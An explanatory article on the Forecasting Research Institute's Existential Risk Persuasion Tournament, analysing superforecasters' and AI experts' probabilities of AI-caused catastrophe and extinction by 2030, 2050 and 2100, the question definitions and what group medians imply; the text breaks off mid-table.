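# Catastrophe and Extinction Forecasts for AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

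## The tournament and its two groups of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people predict the future, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). About half of them were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The rest were domain experts, people who specialise in one of the risks.

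Participants answered two questions about AI. One was whether it would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. The other was whether it would cause extinction, which FRI defined to include any fall in the world population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports the median answers for the period up to 2100. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%.

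Both groups therefore rated catastrophe as several times more likely than extinction. At face value, this means they expected most AI catastrophes to leave many survivors. The ratio is somewhat smaller for the experts (4, compared with 5.6 for the superforecasters), which might mean that experts think a catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction. But it might not, since a pair of group medians is not a belief that any one person holds. What we can infer from these forecasts about expected death tolls and survival depends partly on who made them and under what conditions.

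### Why FRI paired superforecasters with experts

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at FRI, described the project's origins in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic had made large risks vivid, and some people were saying they had foreseen it. Many people cited the table of estimates for each major risk in *The Precipice*, a recent book by the philosopher Toby Ord, but these were one person's opinions. Other estimates were scattered across blogs, reports and a quick survey at a conference, and they rarely used the same definition of the event. A forecast of "AI risk" could refer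 to anything from a nuisance to human extinction. FRI spent about six months writing definitions before asking for forecasts.

Superforecasters had proved accurate on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, but those questions resolved within a year or two and seldom depended on technical knowledge. Experts knew the technology, the pathogens or the weapons, but most had no comparable record as forecasters. Neither qualification fits the task of estimating the probability of an unprecedented event up to 78 years away. Karger's stated aim was to produce a set of reference forecasts that others could compare their own views with, much as economists track professional forecasters' expectations for inflation. FRI also wanted to learn whether argument between the groups would bring their views closer together.

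### Recruitment and numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited many of the superforecasters personally and through a forum that they share. To find experts, FRI wrote to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risk, nuclear risk or climate change, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. According to a passage of the report that a reader quotes beneath FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, two analysts independently classified each applicant by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements after a group discussion. FRI chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, so AI specialists outnumbered those in the other fields. Thirty AI specialists answered the AI catastrophe question and 29 answered the extinction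 question. Karger put the number of nuclear experts at about ten.

Karger called the result a convenience sample, meaning it consists of experts who were willing to spend four months on the exercise and cannot be taken to represent AI researchers in general. The experts' median on each AI question is also easier to shift than the superforecasters' median, because it is based on 29 or 30 answers rather than 88.

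Posts from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) give conflicting sizes for the two groups. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and Hadshar's post repeats those figures. Williams, who wrote up the questions on humanity's long-run future with FRI, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only the second count can be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

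### Four stages

Every participant had to forecast the main risks at up to three horizons, 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

Participants first entered their own probabilities without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might discuss AI with people who knew about pandemics or nuclear weapons. Next, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the two groups argued with each other directly. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

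FRI asked participants for reasons as well as forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. According to Williams, each team summarized its discussion in a shared document that gave the best argument for the team's median, the reasoning behind lower and higher forecasts that the team found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. These documents are the best evidence of what participants had in mind when they distinguished catastrophe from extinction. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

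### Scoring answers that nobody can check

FRI paid forecasters for both useful comments and accurate forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score, a common example, penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

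The method fails for a question about 2100. Few people will work harder today for a small bonus they won't live to receive, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known outcomes so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Shortly before the tournament opened, Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that organisers could instead score forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments when outcomes take too long to be known.

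FRI used a version of this idea, called reciprocal scoring, for questions that resolve after 2030. For example, two AI experts might each believe there is a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. FRI asks both to predict the superforecasters' median, which turns out to be 0.38%. One predicts 0.5% and the other 2%. The first earns the better score for being closer to the median, even though both experts believe the risk of extinction is the same.

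Forecasters rewarded for predicting each other's answers could simply guess what is popular instead of making good forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They cannot confer, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers, including 0, is a stable outcome, because once the other two have settled on it, nobody gains by choosing a different one. But if Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, and everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer, then the only way to win is to do the research. For practical use,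 the paper recommends a less strict rule, with two separate teams and a prize that grows as a forecaster's answer gets closer to the other team's median.

The argument depends heavily on the quality of the people whose answers forecasters have to predict. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic has a reason to move her answer towards theirs. A forecaster who knows something the others do not has a reason to leave it out, though less so when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In an experiment, Karger and colleagues assigned about 1,500 members of the public to one of three conditions: no reward for accuracy, a proper scoring rule, or a reward for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate,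 and both did better than the unrewarded one. Because those questions resolved soon, the experiment only indirectly supports using the method for forecasts about 2100.

The XPT's incentives affect how its medians should be read. Hadshar lists them as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys, but Karger's account to Rodriguez and Harris is more qualified. Participants gave three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. Only the two predictions could earn them money, but FRI's report concentrates on their own beliefs. Nobody had to disguise a private view in order to win, but participants also had no financial incentive to keep their catastrophe and extinction answers in sensible proportion to each other. For that, FRI relied on the participants' care and on the pressure of explaining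 themselves to a team.

### Little convergence

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the full results in 2023 as a working paper of more than 750 pages, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a much shorter version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other in four months of discussion. FRI wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it had expected deliberation and argument to make forecasters update on one another's views. It reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

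AI extinction by 2100 was one of the few questions on which the two groups' forecasts moved closer together. In the private first stage, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%, so almost all of the movement came from the experts. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

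Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion. It is statistically significant by a conventional test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which is doubtful because the participants had spent months reading each other's comments. News during those months may also have reassured some experts. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought this made changes in belief much harder to measure but had little effect on the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs either.

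The format may have been partly to blame. Participants argued in writing on an online platform, with no scheduled calls and nobody to steer discussions towards the point in dispute. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous members. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the conversation ended there.

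Karger and colleagues offer a less forgiving explanation in the journal article. Ideal reasoners who revised their probabilities as evidence came in should have moved towards each other. People who look for evidence that confirms their existing view would not, and they are freer to do this when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The overestimate is the stronger evidence because FRI could check it without waiting for 2100. However, it concerns only the proponents of AI risk and doesn't explain why the superforecasters also kept to their views.

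More time does not seem to resolve the disagreement. In a follow-up project, FRI brought together 22 people who were either strongly concerned or strongly sceptical about AI risk, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on that subject alone. Karger judged that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments, but their views still converged very little.

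## What the catastrophe and extinction questions counted

The two groups gave different forecasts for the same two events. The extinction question, as Hadshar reproduces it, asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For the catastrophe question, Hadshar gives only the two limits, 10% of humans and five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a package of code and anonymised forecasts for reproducing the results, contains the full text of both questions and the clarifications the institute sent to participants.

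FRI used the same definition of extinction when it later interviewed 24 people about what would change their minds on AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees* that the population has to fall below 5,000 "at any time" before 2100, so a brief dip counts even if the population later recovers.

For an extinction to count as caused by AI, AI has to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This includes events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year. The rule can therefore include wars in which people supply the weapons. In the team documents that Hadshar quotes on the catastrophe question, one team worried that armed forces would build AI into nuclear planning without understanding it. Another imagined a military computer virus that passes a simulated attack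 and then launches a real one. AI would count as a cause in either case if the war would not have happened without it. The "but for" test is not met if a government uses AI in a war that it would have fought just as destructively anyway.

The one-year limit is harder to apply. Suppose that AI ruins the world's farmland in 2060 and then breaks down, and that hunger brings the population below 5,000 in 2067. If "the event" is the ruin of the farmland, AI counts as the cause of the extinction. If it is the population's fall below 5,000, AI might not count, because its involvement ended seven years earlier. The summary by McCaslin and colleagues is consistent with both readings.

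### The thresholds in numbers of people

The world's population reached about 8 billion in 2022, so a catastrophe in the XPT meant at least 800 million deaths, and more if the population grew. According to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), the Global Challenges Foundation also uses a threshold of 10% of the world's population, but Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

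For extinction, no more than 4,999 people could remain out of 8 billion, a loss of more than 99.9999% of humanity. That is only ten times as many deaths as the catastrophe threshold, but a disaster that just qualifies as a catastrophe leaves 7.2 billion people alive. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, set its own upper threshold at the loss of 95% of the population. A disaster with 100 million survivors would meet that threshold but fall far short of the XPT's threshold for extinction.

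Some participants may not have kept this distance in mind. In its document, one team objected to the catastrophe scenario by citing "the high bar needed to kill 10% of the population" and the logistics of doing so. It objected to the extinction scenario in almost the same words, with "nearly all" in place of "10%".

### When the ratio is a conditional probability

An extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast for the same date can be called the implied extinction share. For the 2100 medians, it is 18% among the superforecasters and 25% among the AI experts. Even for one person's pair of forecasts, every extinction must also count as a catastrophe for this share to equal the probability that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction.

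Write C for a catastrophe by 2100 and E for an extinction by 2100. By definition, the probability of extinction given catastrophe is

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C).

If every extinction is also a catastrophe, "E and C" is the same event as E, and the right-hand side becomes P(E) / P(C), the implied extinction share. The extinction outcomes are then nested inside the catastrophe outcomes. If some extinctions happen without a catastrophe, the share includes an extra term:

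P(E) / P(C) = P(E | C) + P(E and not C) / P(C).

A forecaster might give a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction, but think that a quarter of the extinction risk comes from events that would not count as a catastrophe. Her implied extinction share would be 20%, but her actual probability of extinction given catastrophe would be 15%.

Nesting also requires the same rule for attributing deaths to AI in both questions. McCaslin and colleagues describe that rule only for extinction. If FRI had applied a stricter rule to catastrophes, some borderline events could have counted as AI extinctions but not as AI catastrophes.

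### Testing the definitions on cases

Seven imagined outcomes show where the boundaries lie. In each of them AI is the cause, and the deadline is 2100.

| Outcome | Catastrophe? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dies within a year and the rest rebuild | Yes | No |
| The population falls by 90% over forty years | Yes | No |
| The population falls by half over forty years, at a constant percentage rate | No | No |
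| Births stop everywhere, but AI kills nobody | No | No, because 2100 comes too soon |
| A fifth of humanity dies in 2097 and the survivors die out in 2104 | Yes | No |
| All but 4,000 people die within a year | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes permanent control and kills nobody | No | No |

The sudden death of half of humanity would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction, whether the four billion survivors lived in permanent ruin or rebuilt their cities within a generation.

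A 90% fall in population over forty years would count as a catastrophe, because it must include at least one five-year period in which more than 10% of people die. Forty years contain eight such periods. If fewer than 10% of the people alive at the start of each one died during it, more than 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the original number would remain at the end, and births could only raise that figure. A slower decline can stay below the limit. If the population halves over forty years at a constant rate, about 8.3% of people die in each five-year period, and neither question resolves "yes", even though the four billion deaths are five times the number that would count as a catastrophe within five years.

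The same arithmetic limits how nesting can fail. AI cannot kill enough people to reduce the population from 8 billion to below 5,000 by 2100 without crossing the catastrophe threshold. If it killed just under 10% of humanity in each of sixteen five-year periods, enough to cover 2022 to 2100, about 19% (0.9¹⁶), or 1.5 billion people, would remain. Falling below 5,000 at that rate would take more than 650 years.

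A collapse in births is the clearest counterexample in principle. If AI somehow led people to stop having children, humanity could die out without any unusual deaths, and there would be an extinction without a catastrophe. It would also be debatable whether AI had caused "the deaths", as the rule on causation requires, if everyone had died of old age. But extinction could not happen this way within the XPT's horizons. If the last child had been born at the end of 2022, that child would turn 78 in 2100, and at ordinary death rates hundreds of millions of people would still be alive. Even if AI also killed people at just under the catastrophe rate throughout, tens of millions would be left.

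The remaining exceptions are contrived. For example, some other disaster might reduce humanity to 5,200 people, and AI might then kill 300 of them. AI would have brought the population below 5,000 while killing less than 6% of the people then alive. Hardly anyone's forecast can have depended on a case like this, so it is reasonable to treat the XPT's extinctions as a subset of its catastrophes, provided that the same rule on causation applied to both.

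Extinctions by 2100 are still a subset of catastrophes by 2100. But the deaths in 2097 count as a catastrophe, while the extinction that follows comes after the deadline and does not count. The implied extinction share therefore estimates the chance that a catastrophe by 2100 is also an extinction by 2100, not the chance that the survivors eventually die out. The difference matters most for catastrophes near the end of the century.

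With 4,000 survivors, the answer to the extinction question is "yes", even though humanity is not extinct and might recover. If 6,000 people survived until 2100 and died out ten years later, the answer would be "no". FRI did not apply this threshold to every question. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of "human extinction" assuming artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, and Hadshar notes that the survey did not define the term further. A respondent could reasonably have thought that 4,000 survivors did not count as extinction.

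### Control without deaths

Neither question counted permanent AI control without deaths, however bad life under it might be. Other surveys have included it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave this more than a 10% chance. The XPT's AI experts seem much less worried, at 3%, but they answered a narrower question, and one version of the survey question had no deadline.

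The same difficulty came up in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A reader noted that 13 forecasters from a group called Samotsvety had given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, and asked how to reconcile this with the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of catastrophe. Someone replied that the two numbers were hard to compare directly, but that the difference was large enough to suggest a real disagreement. A person could consistently hold both views if they expected most takeovers to leave nearly everyone alive.

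### Why FRI chose these two outcomes

Despite its name, the tournament did not ask about existential catastrophe, which Ord defines in *The Precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar notes that this is strictly broader than the XPT's definition of extinction. It includes permanent loss of control, for instance. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves considers human extinction a useful concept that leaves out some of the cases people who study these risks care about.

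A reader of the XPT's AI results asked why the tournament had left out existential catastrophe. Hadshar replied that the questions predated her involvement. She guessed, as the reader had suggested, that FRI picked extinction and catastrophe because they are easier to turn into questions with clear answers.

FRI's later work makes the guess plausible. For the 2023 follow-up with concerned and sceptical participants, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, did define existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, which nobody could ever check. The definition leaves out a takeover after which the economy booms and many people survive, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately when AI would displace humans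 as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some participants would not necessarily have regarded this displacement as a bad outcome.

Loss of control can be measured on a smaller scale, but this takes a long list of conditions. One question by McCaslin and colleagues would resolve "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country did one of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. A similar list for permanent control of the whole world would have to specify how much power people must lose and how anyone could tell that they would never regain it.

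Counting deaths and survivors avoids these problems. It also let FRI use the same two thresholds for other dangers. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but they put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

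## How large the gap was in each group

Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast gives the chance of a catastrophe that leaves at least 5,000 people alive. This is another way to compare the two forecasts, alongside the implied extinction share. Both calculations use each group's medians, which may not match any one person's beliefs.

Hadshar gives FRI's medians for all three horizons. The last three columns of this table come from simple arithmetic on those medians.

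| Group | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Difference (percentage points) | Catastrophe-to-extinction ratio | Implied extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0099 | 100 | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 0.70 | 24 | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.75 | 5.6 | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 0.33 | 17.5 | 6% |
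| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 3.9 | 4.5 | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 9 | 4 | 25% |

If the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 are right, AI causes a catastrophe in 213 of 10,000 possible futures, and 38 of those catastrophes are extinctions. If the experts' medians are right, AI causes a catastrophe in 1,200 of them, including 300 extinctions. Humanity survives the catastrophe in 175 futures under the superforecasters' medians and 900 under the experts'.

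At every date, the experts gave extinction a higher probability than the superforecasters gave catastrophe. For example, the experts gave a 3% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity by then.

The superforecasters' ratio of 100 for 2030 is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from dividing one in 10,000 by one in a million, and both look like round numbers that people choose when they mean "very unlikely" and "almost impossible". If the median extinction forecast had been two in a million, the ratio would have been 50. The ratios for 2050 and 2100 are less sensitive to such small changes.

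### Percentage points and ratios

From 2030 to 2100, the gap between the superforecasters' catastrophe and extinction forecasts grew from about 0.01 to 1.75 percentage points, but the ratio of the first to the second fell from 100 to 5.6. The experts' gap also grew in percentage points and shrank as a ratio. Saying that the gap "narrows" at later dates is therefore ambiguous. The chance of a catastrophe with survivors rises because there is more time for one to happen, but such catastrophes make up a smaller share of all the catastrophes the forecasters expect.

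The difference and the ratio also conflict when the two groups are compared at a single date. By 2100, the experts' gap was about five times as large as the superforecasters' in percentage points (9 against 1.75), but their ratio was smaller (4 against 5.6). The experts' gap was larger in percentage points because they thought catastrophes of every kind were much more likely. Their forecasts implied a 75% chance that humanity would survive a catastrophe, slightly lower than the superforecasters' 82%.

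The difference in percentage points between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts cannot measure optimism about survival. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction, while another gives 40% and 39%. Both have a gap of one percentage point, but the first thinks half of all catastrophes would leave survivors, while the second thinks almost none would.

The ratio has the opposite weakness. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 4% chance and extinction 1% has the same ratio as one who gives them 0.04% and 0.01%, although the first thinks a catastrophe with survivors is a hundred times more likely. Someone deciding how much food to store for the survivors of an AI catastrophe would need the difference in percentage points, which is the probability that there will be a catastrophe with survivors. The ratio, or the implied extinction share, shows how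 deadly the forecasters expect a catastrophe to be.

The two groups' forecasts for 2100 differ by 9.9 percentage points for catastrophe and only 2.6 for extinction. But the relative gap is larger for extinction, where the experts' forecast is 7.9 times the superforecasters', compared with 5.6 times for catastrophe. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger called the disagreement over catastrophe "a little more muted" in relative terms, but added that a gap of ten percentage points was still very large.

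The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gap was almost the same for extinction by nuclear war as for AI. The experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, even though the two forecasts were less than half a percentage point apart.

### Splitting the disagreement over extinction

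The experts might have given a higher extinction forecast because they thought a catastrophe was more likely, or because they thought a catastrophe was more likely to kill nearly everyone. The medians allow an estimate of how much each belief contributed.

The chance of extinction is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the chance of extinction given catastrophe:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C).

Dividing the experts' version of this equation by the superforecasters' version gives

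(experts' P(E) / superforecasters' P(E)) = (experts' P(C) / superforecasters' P(C)) × (experts' P(E | C) / superforecasters' P(E | C)).

With the medians for 2100, and the implied extinction shares standing in for P(E | C), this becomes

3 / 0.38 = (12 / 2.13) × (25 / 17.8), or 7.9 = 5.6 × 1.4.

The experts' extinction forecast was 7.9 times as high because they thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely, and thought a catastrophe was 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction. (It is a coincidence that 5.6 is also the superforecasters' own catastrophe-to-extinction ratio for 2100.)

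If the superforecasters kept their 2.13% forecast for catastrophe but adopted the experts' view that a quarter of catastrophes would end in extinction, their extinction forecast would rise from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they instead adopted the experts' 12% forecast for catastrophe but kept their own view of how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction, their extinction forecast would rise to 2.14%, most of the way to the experts' 3%.

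If the superforecasters had kept their catastrophe forecast but decided that every AI catastrophe would end in extinction, their extinction forecast would have risen only to 2.13%, still below the experts' forecast. The experts could have reached the superforecasters' 0.38% without changing their own catastrophe forecast, but only by believing that 97% of catastrophes would leave survivors.

The percentage of the disagreement that each factor accounts for depends on which changes first, because a change in one has a larger effect when the other is already high. The extinction forecasts differ by 2.62 percentage points. If the superforecasters adopt the experts' implied extinction share first and their catastrophe forecast second, the change in the catastrophe forecast accounts for 94% of the increase. In the reverse order, it accounts for 67%.

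Logarithms avoid this problem, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log 7.9 = log 5.6 + log 1.4.

On this scale, differences in the catastrophe forecasts account for about 84% of the disagreement over extinction by 2100, and differences in the implied extinction shares account for the other 16%. The split is the same whichever of the two is changed first. So the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

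The split is different at the earlier dates. Each of the first three numeric columns in this table shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| By | Extinction | Catastrophe | Implied extinction share | Part of the disagreement due to catastrophe forecasts (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 35 | 5.7 | 67% |
| 2050 | 37 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 53% |
| 2100 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 84% |

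In the forecasts for 2050, almost half of the disagreement was about how deadly a catastrophe would be. The superforecasters' medians imply that 96% of AI catastrophes by that date would leave survivors, while the experts' imply 78%. The factor for 2030 is slightly larger, at 5.7, but it matters less in practice because both groups' medians imply that survivors would be very likely (99% and 94%). The 2050 forecasts therefore show a real difference of opinion about survival more clearly than those for 2030 or 2100.

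The two parts of the disagreement also shrank at different times. Between 2030 and 2050, the ratio between the groups' catastrophe forecasts fell from 35 to 6.8, while their disagreement about the implied extinction share hardly changed. Between 2050 and 2100, the catastrophe ratio fell only to 5.6, but the ratio for the implied extinction share fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Most of the drop in the extinction-share ratio came from the superforecasters, whose extinction forecast rose almost thirteenfold while their catastrophe forecast roughly tripled.

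### How firm the split is

A factor of 1.4 is small compared with the uncertainty in the medians. According to one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the median forecast of extinction from all causes by 2100 was twice the bottom for superforecasters and three times the bottom for domain experts. The interval for the 29 AI experts' forecast of AI extinction is unlikely to be much narrower. Nearly the same people answered both AI questions, so some of the error may cancel when one median is divided by the other. Even so, these medians are weak evidence that experts expected a catastrophe by 2100 to be any deadlier than superforecasters did.

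The medians also depend on whose forecasts are counted. Hadshar reports that FRI recalculated the tournament medians using only the people who replied to its post-tournament survey, so that the two could be compared. The median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.38% to 0.225% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 3% to 2% among the 21 experts.

Hadshar gives no catastrophe medians for these smaller groups. If they matched those of the full groups, the implied extinction shares would fall to 11% for superforecasters and 17% for experts. The experts' extinction forecast would be 8.9 times the superforecasters', the product of the same factor of 5.6 for catastrophe and a factor of 1.6 for the extinction share. The catastrophe forecasts would still account for 79% of the disagreement. The implied extinction shares are therefore quite sensitive to the choice of group, but the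 conclusion that superforecasters and experts disagreed mainly about catastrophe is less sensitive to it.

Small errors in quoting the medians can matter more. Hadshar's post describes the experts' forecasts for 2100 as around four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and around ten times for extinction, but the medians in the same post give ratios of 5.6 and 7.9. With the rounder numbers, the factor for deadliness would be 2.5 instead of 1.4, and the catastrophe forecasts would account for only 60% of the disagreement. A reader who used them would greatly overestimate how much the groups disagreed about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe.

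### The forecasts for all causes

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chances of catastrophe and extinction from any cause. It reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 20% and 6%. These experts came from every field in the tournament, not only AI.

The superforecasters' catastrophe forecast here was 9 times their extinction forecast, and the experts' was 3.3 times theirs. These ratios are further apart than the ones for AI by 2100, which were 5.6 and 4. They imply that extinction accounts for 11% of the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast and 30% of the experts'.

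The experts' forecast for extinction from any cause was six times the superforecasters'. Their forecast for catastrophe was 2.2 times as high, and their implied probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction was 2.7 times as high. On a log scale, the catastrophe forecasts account for about 45% of the gap, so the groups disagreed slightly more about whether a catastrophe would cause extinction than about whether one would happen. For AI alone, the catastrophe forecasts account for 84% of the gap.

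In the interview, Karger pointed out that the experts were six times as concerned as the superforecasters about extinction, but only about twice as concerned about catastrophe. Rodriguez suggested that the groups might therefore be closer to agreeing about catastrophe. Their catastrophe forecasts were closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points, with a gap of 11 points compared with 5 for extinction.

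The superforecasters' lower implied extinction share for all causes makes sense, because AI made up only part of the danger they saw. Nuclear war made up much of the rest, and their medians suggest they expected a nuclear catastrophe to almost always leave survivors. AI accounted for less than a quarter of their forecast for catastrophe from all causes (2.13% out of 9.05%), but 38% of their forecast for extinction.

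The share of risk that superforecasters attributed to AI changed considerably with the forecast date. Hadshar reports that their median forecasts for 2030 were 0.85% for catastrophe from any cause and 0.01% for extinction, with AI accounting for about 1% of each. For 2050, the medians were 3.85% and 0.3%, with AI accounting for 19% of the catastrophe risk and 10% of the extinction risk. AI made up a clearly larger share of the extinction risk than of the catastrophe risk only in the forecasts for 2100.

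These comparisons are approximate, because FRI asked about all causes separately instead of adding up the forecasts for each danger. The superforecasters' median forecasts of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 8%, close to their 9.05% for all causes. But their median extinction forecasts for the same dangers add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. They may have had other dangers in mind, or the totals may differ because medians do not generally add up. If 8% and 0.47% were the right totals, the implied extinction share would be 6% rather than 11%, and the superforecasters would look even more confident that humanity would survive a catastrophe.

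The experts' forecasts are harder to combine. If the same people had given both the AI and all-cause medians, AI would account for 12 of the 20 percentage points of catastrophe risk and 3 of the 6 points of extinction risk, ignoring any overlap between causes. The implied extinction share for all other causes would then be about 38%, compared with 25% for AI. This is implausible, since the nuclear experts gave only a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war. More likely, the 12% and 3% reflect the views of about 30 AI specialists, while the 20% and 6% come from a larger and more varied group. The all-cause figures therefore cannot show how much of the experts' concern about extinction was due to AI.

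The AI and all-causes medians are also easy to confuse. Early in the interview, Karger correctly gave the AI extinction medians as 3% and 0.38%, but he later recalled them as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for all causes. Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post that summarises the tournament, gives the experts' forecast for catastrophe from all causes as 28.95% instead of 20%. With that figure, the experts would seem 3.2 times as concerned as the superforecasters about catastrophe, and the result of the split would be reversed, because the catastrophe forecasts would appear to account for about 65% of the disagreement over extinction instead of 45%.

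## What group medians can and cannot show about individuals

The implied extinction share for superforecasters by 2100 is 18%, but a typical superforecaster may not think an AI catastrophe has an 18% chance of ending in extinction, because the median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe may come from different people.

Three imaginary forecasters show how misleading the result can be.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Personal extinction share |
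|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Tom | 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Ravi | 30% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 0.3% | 1% |

The median catastrophe forecast is Tom's 2%, and the median extinction forecast is Ravi's 0.3%. Dividing 0.3% by 2% implies a 15% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, but nobody in the group believes that. Maya thinks a catastrophe would very probably end in extinction, while Tom and Ravi think it almost certainly wouldn't. The median of their own estimates of this chance is 1%.

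The XPT's medians leave just as much room. Both of these invented groups have the superforecasters' medians for 2100, 2.13% and 0.38%.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Personal shares | Median share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
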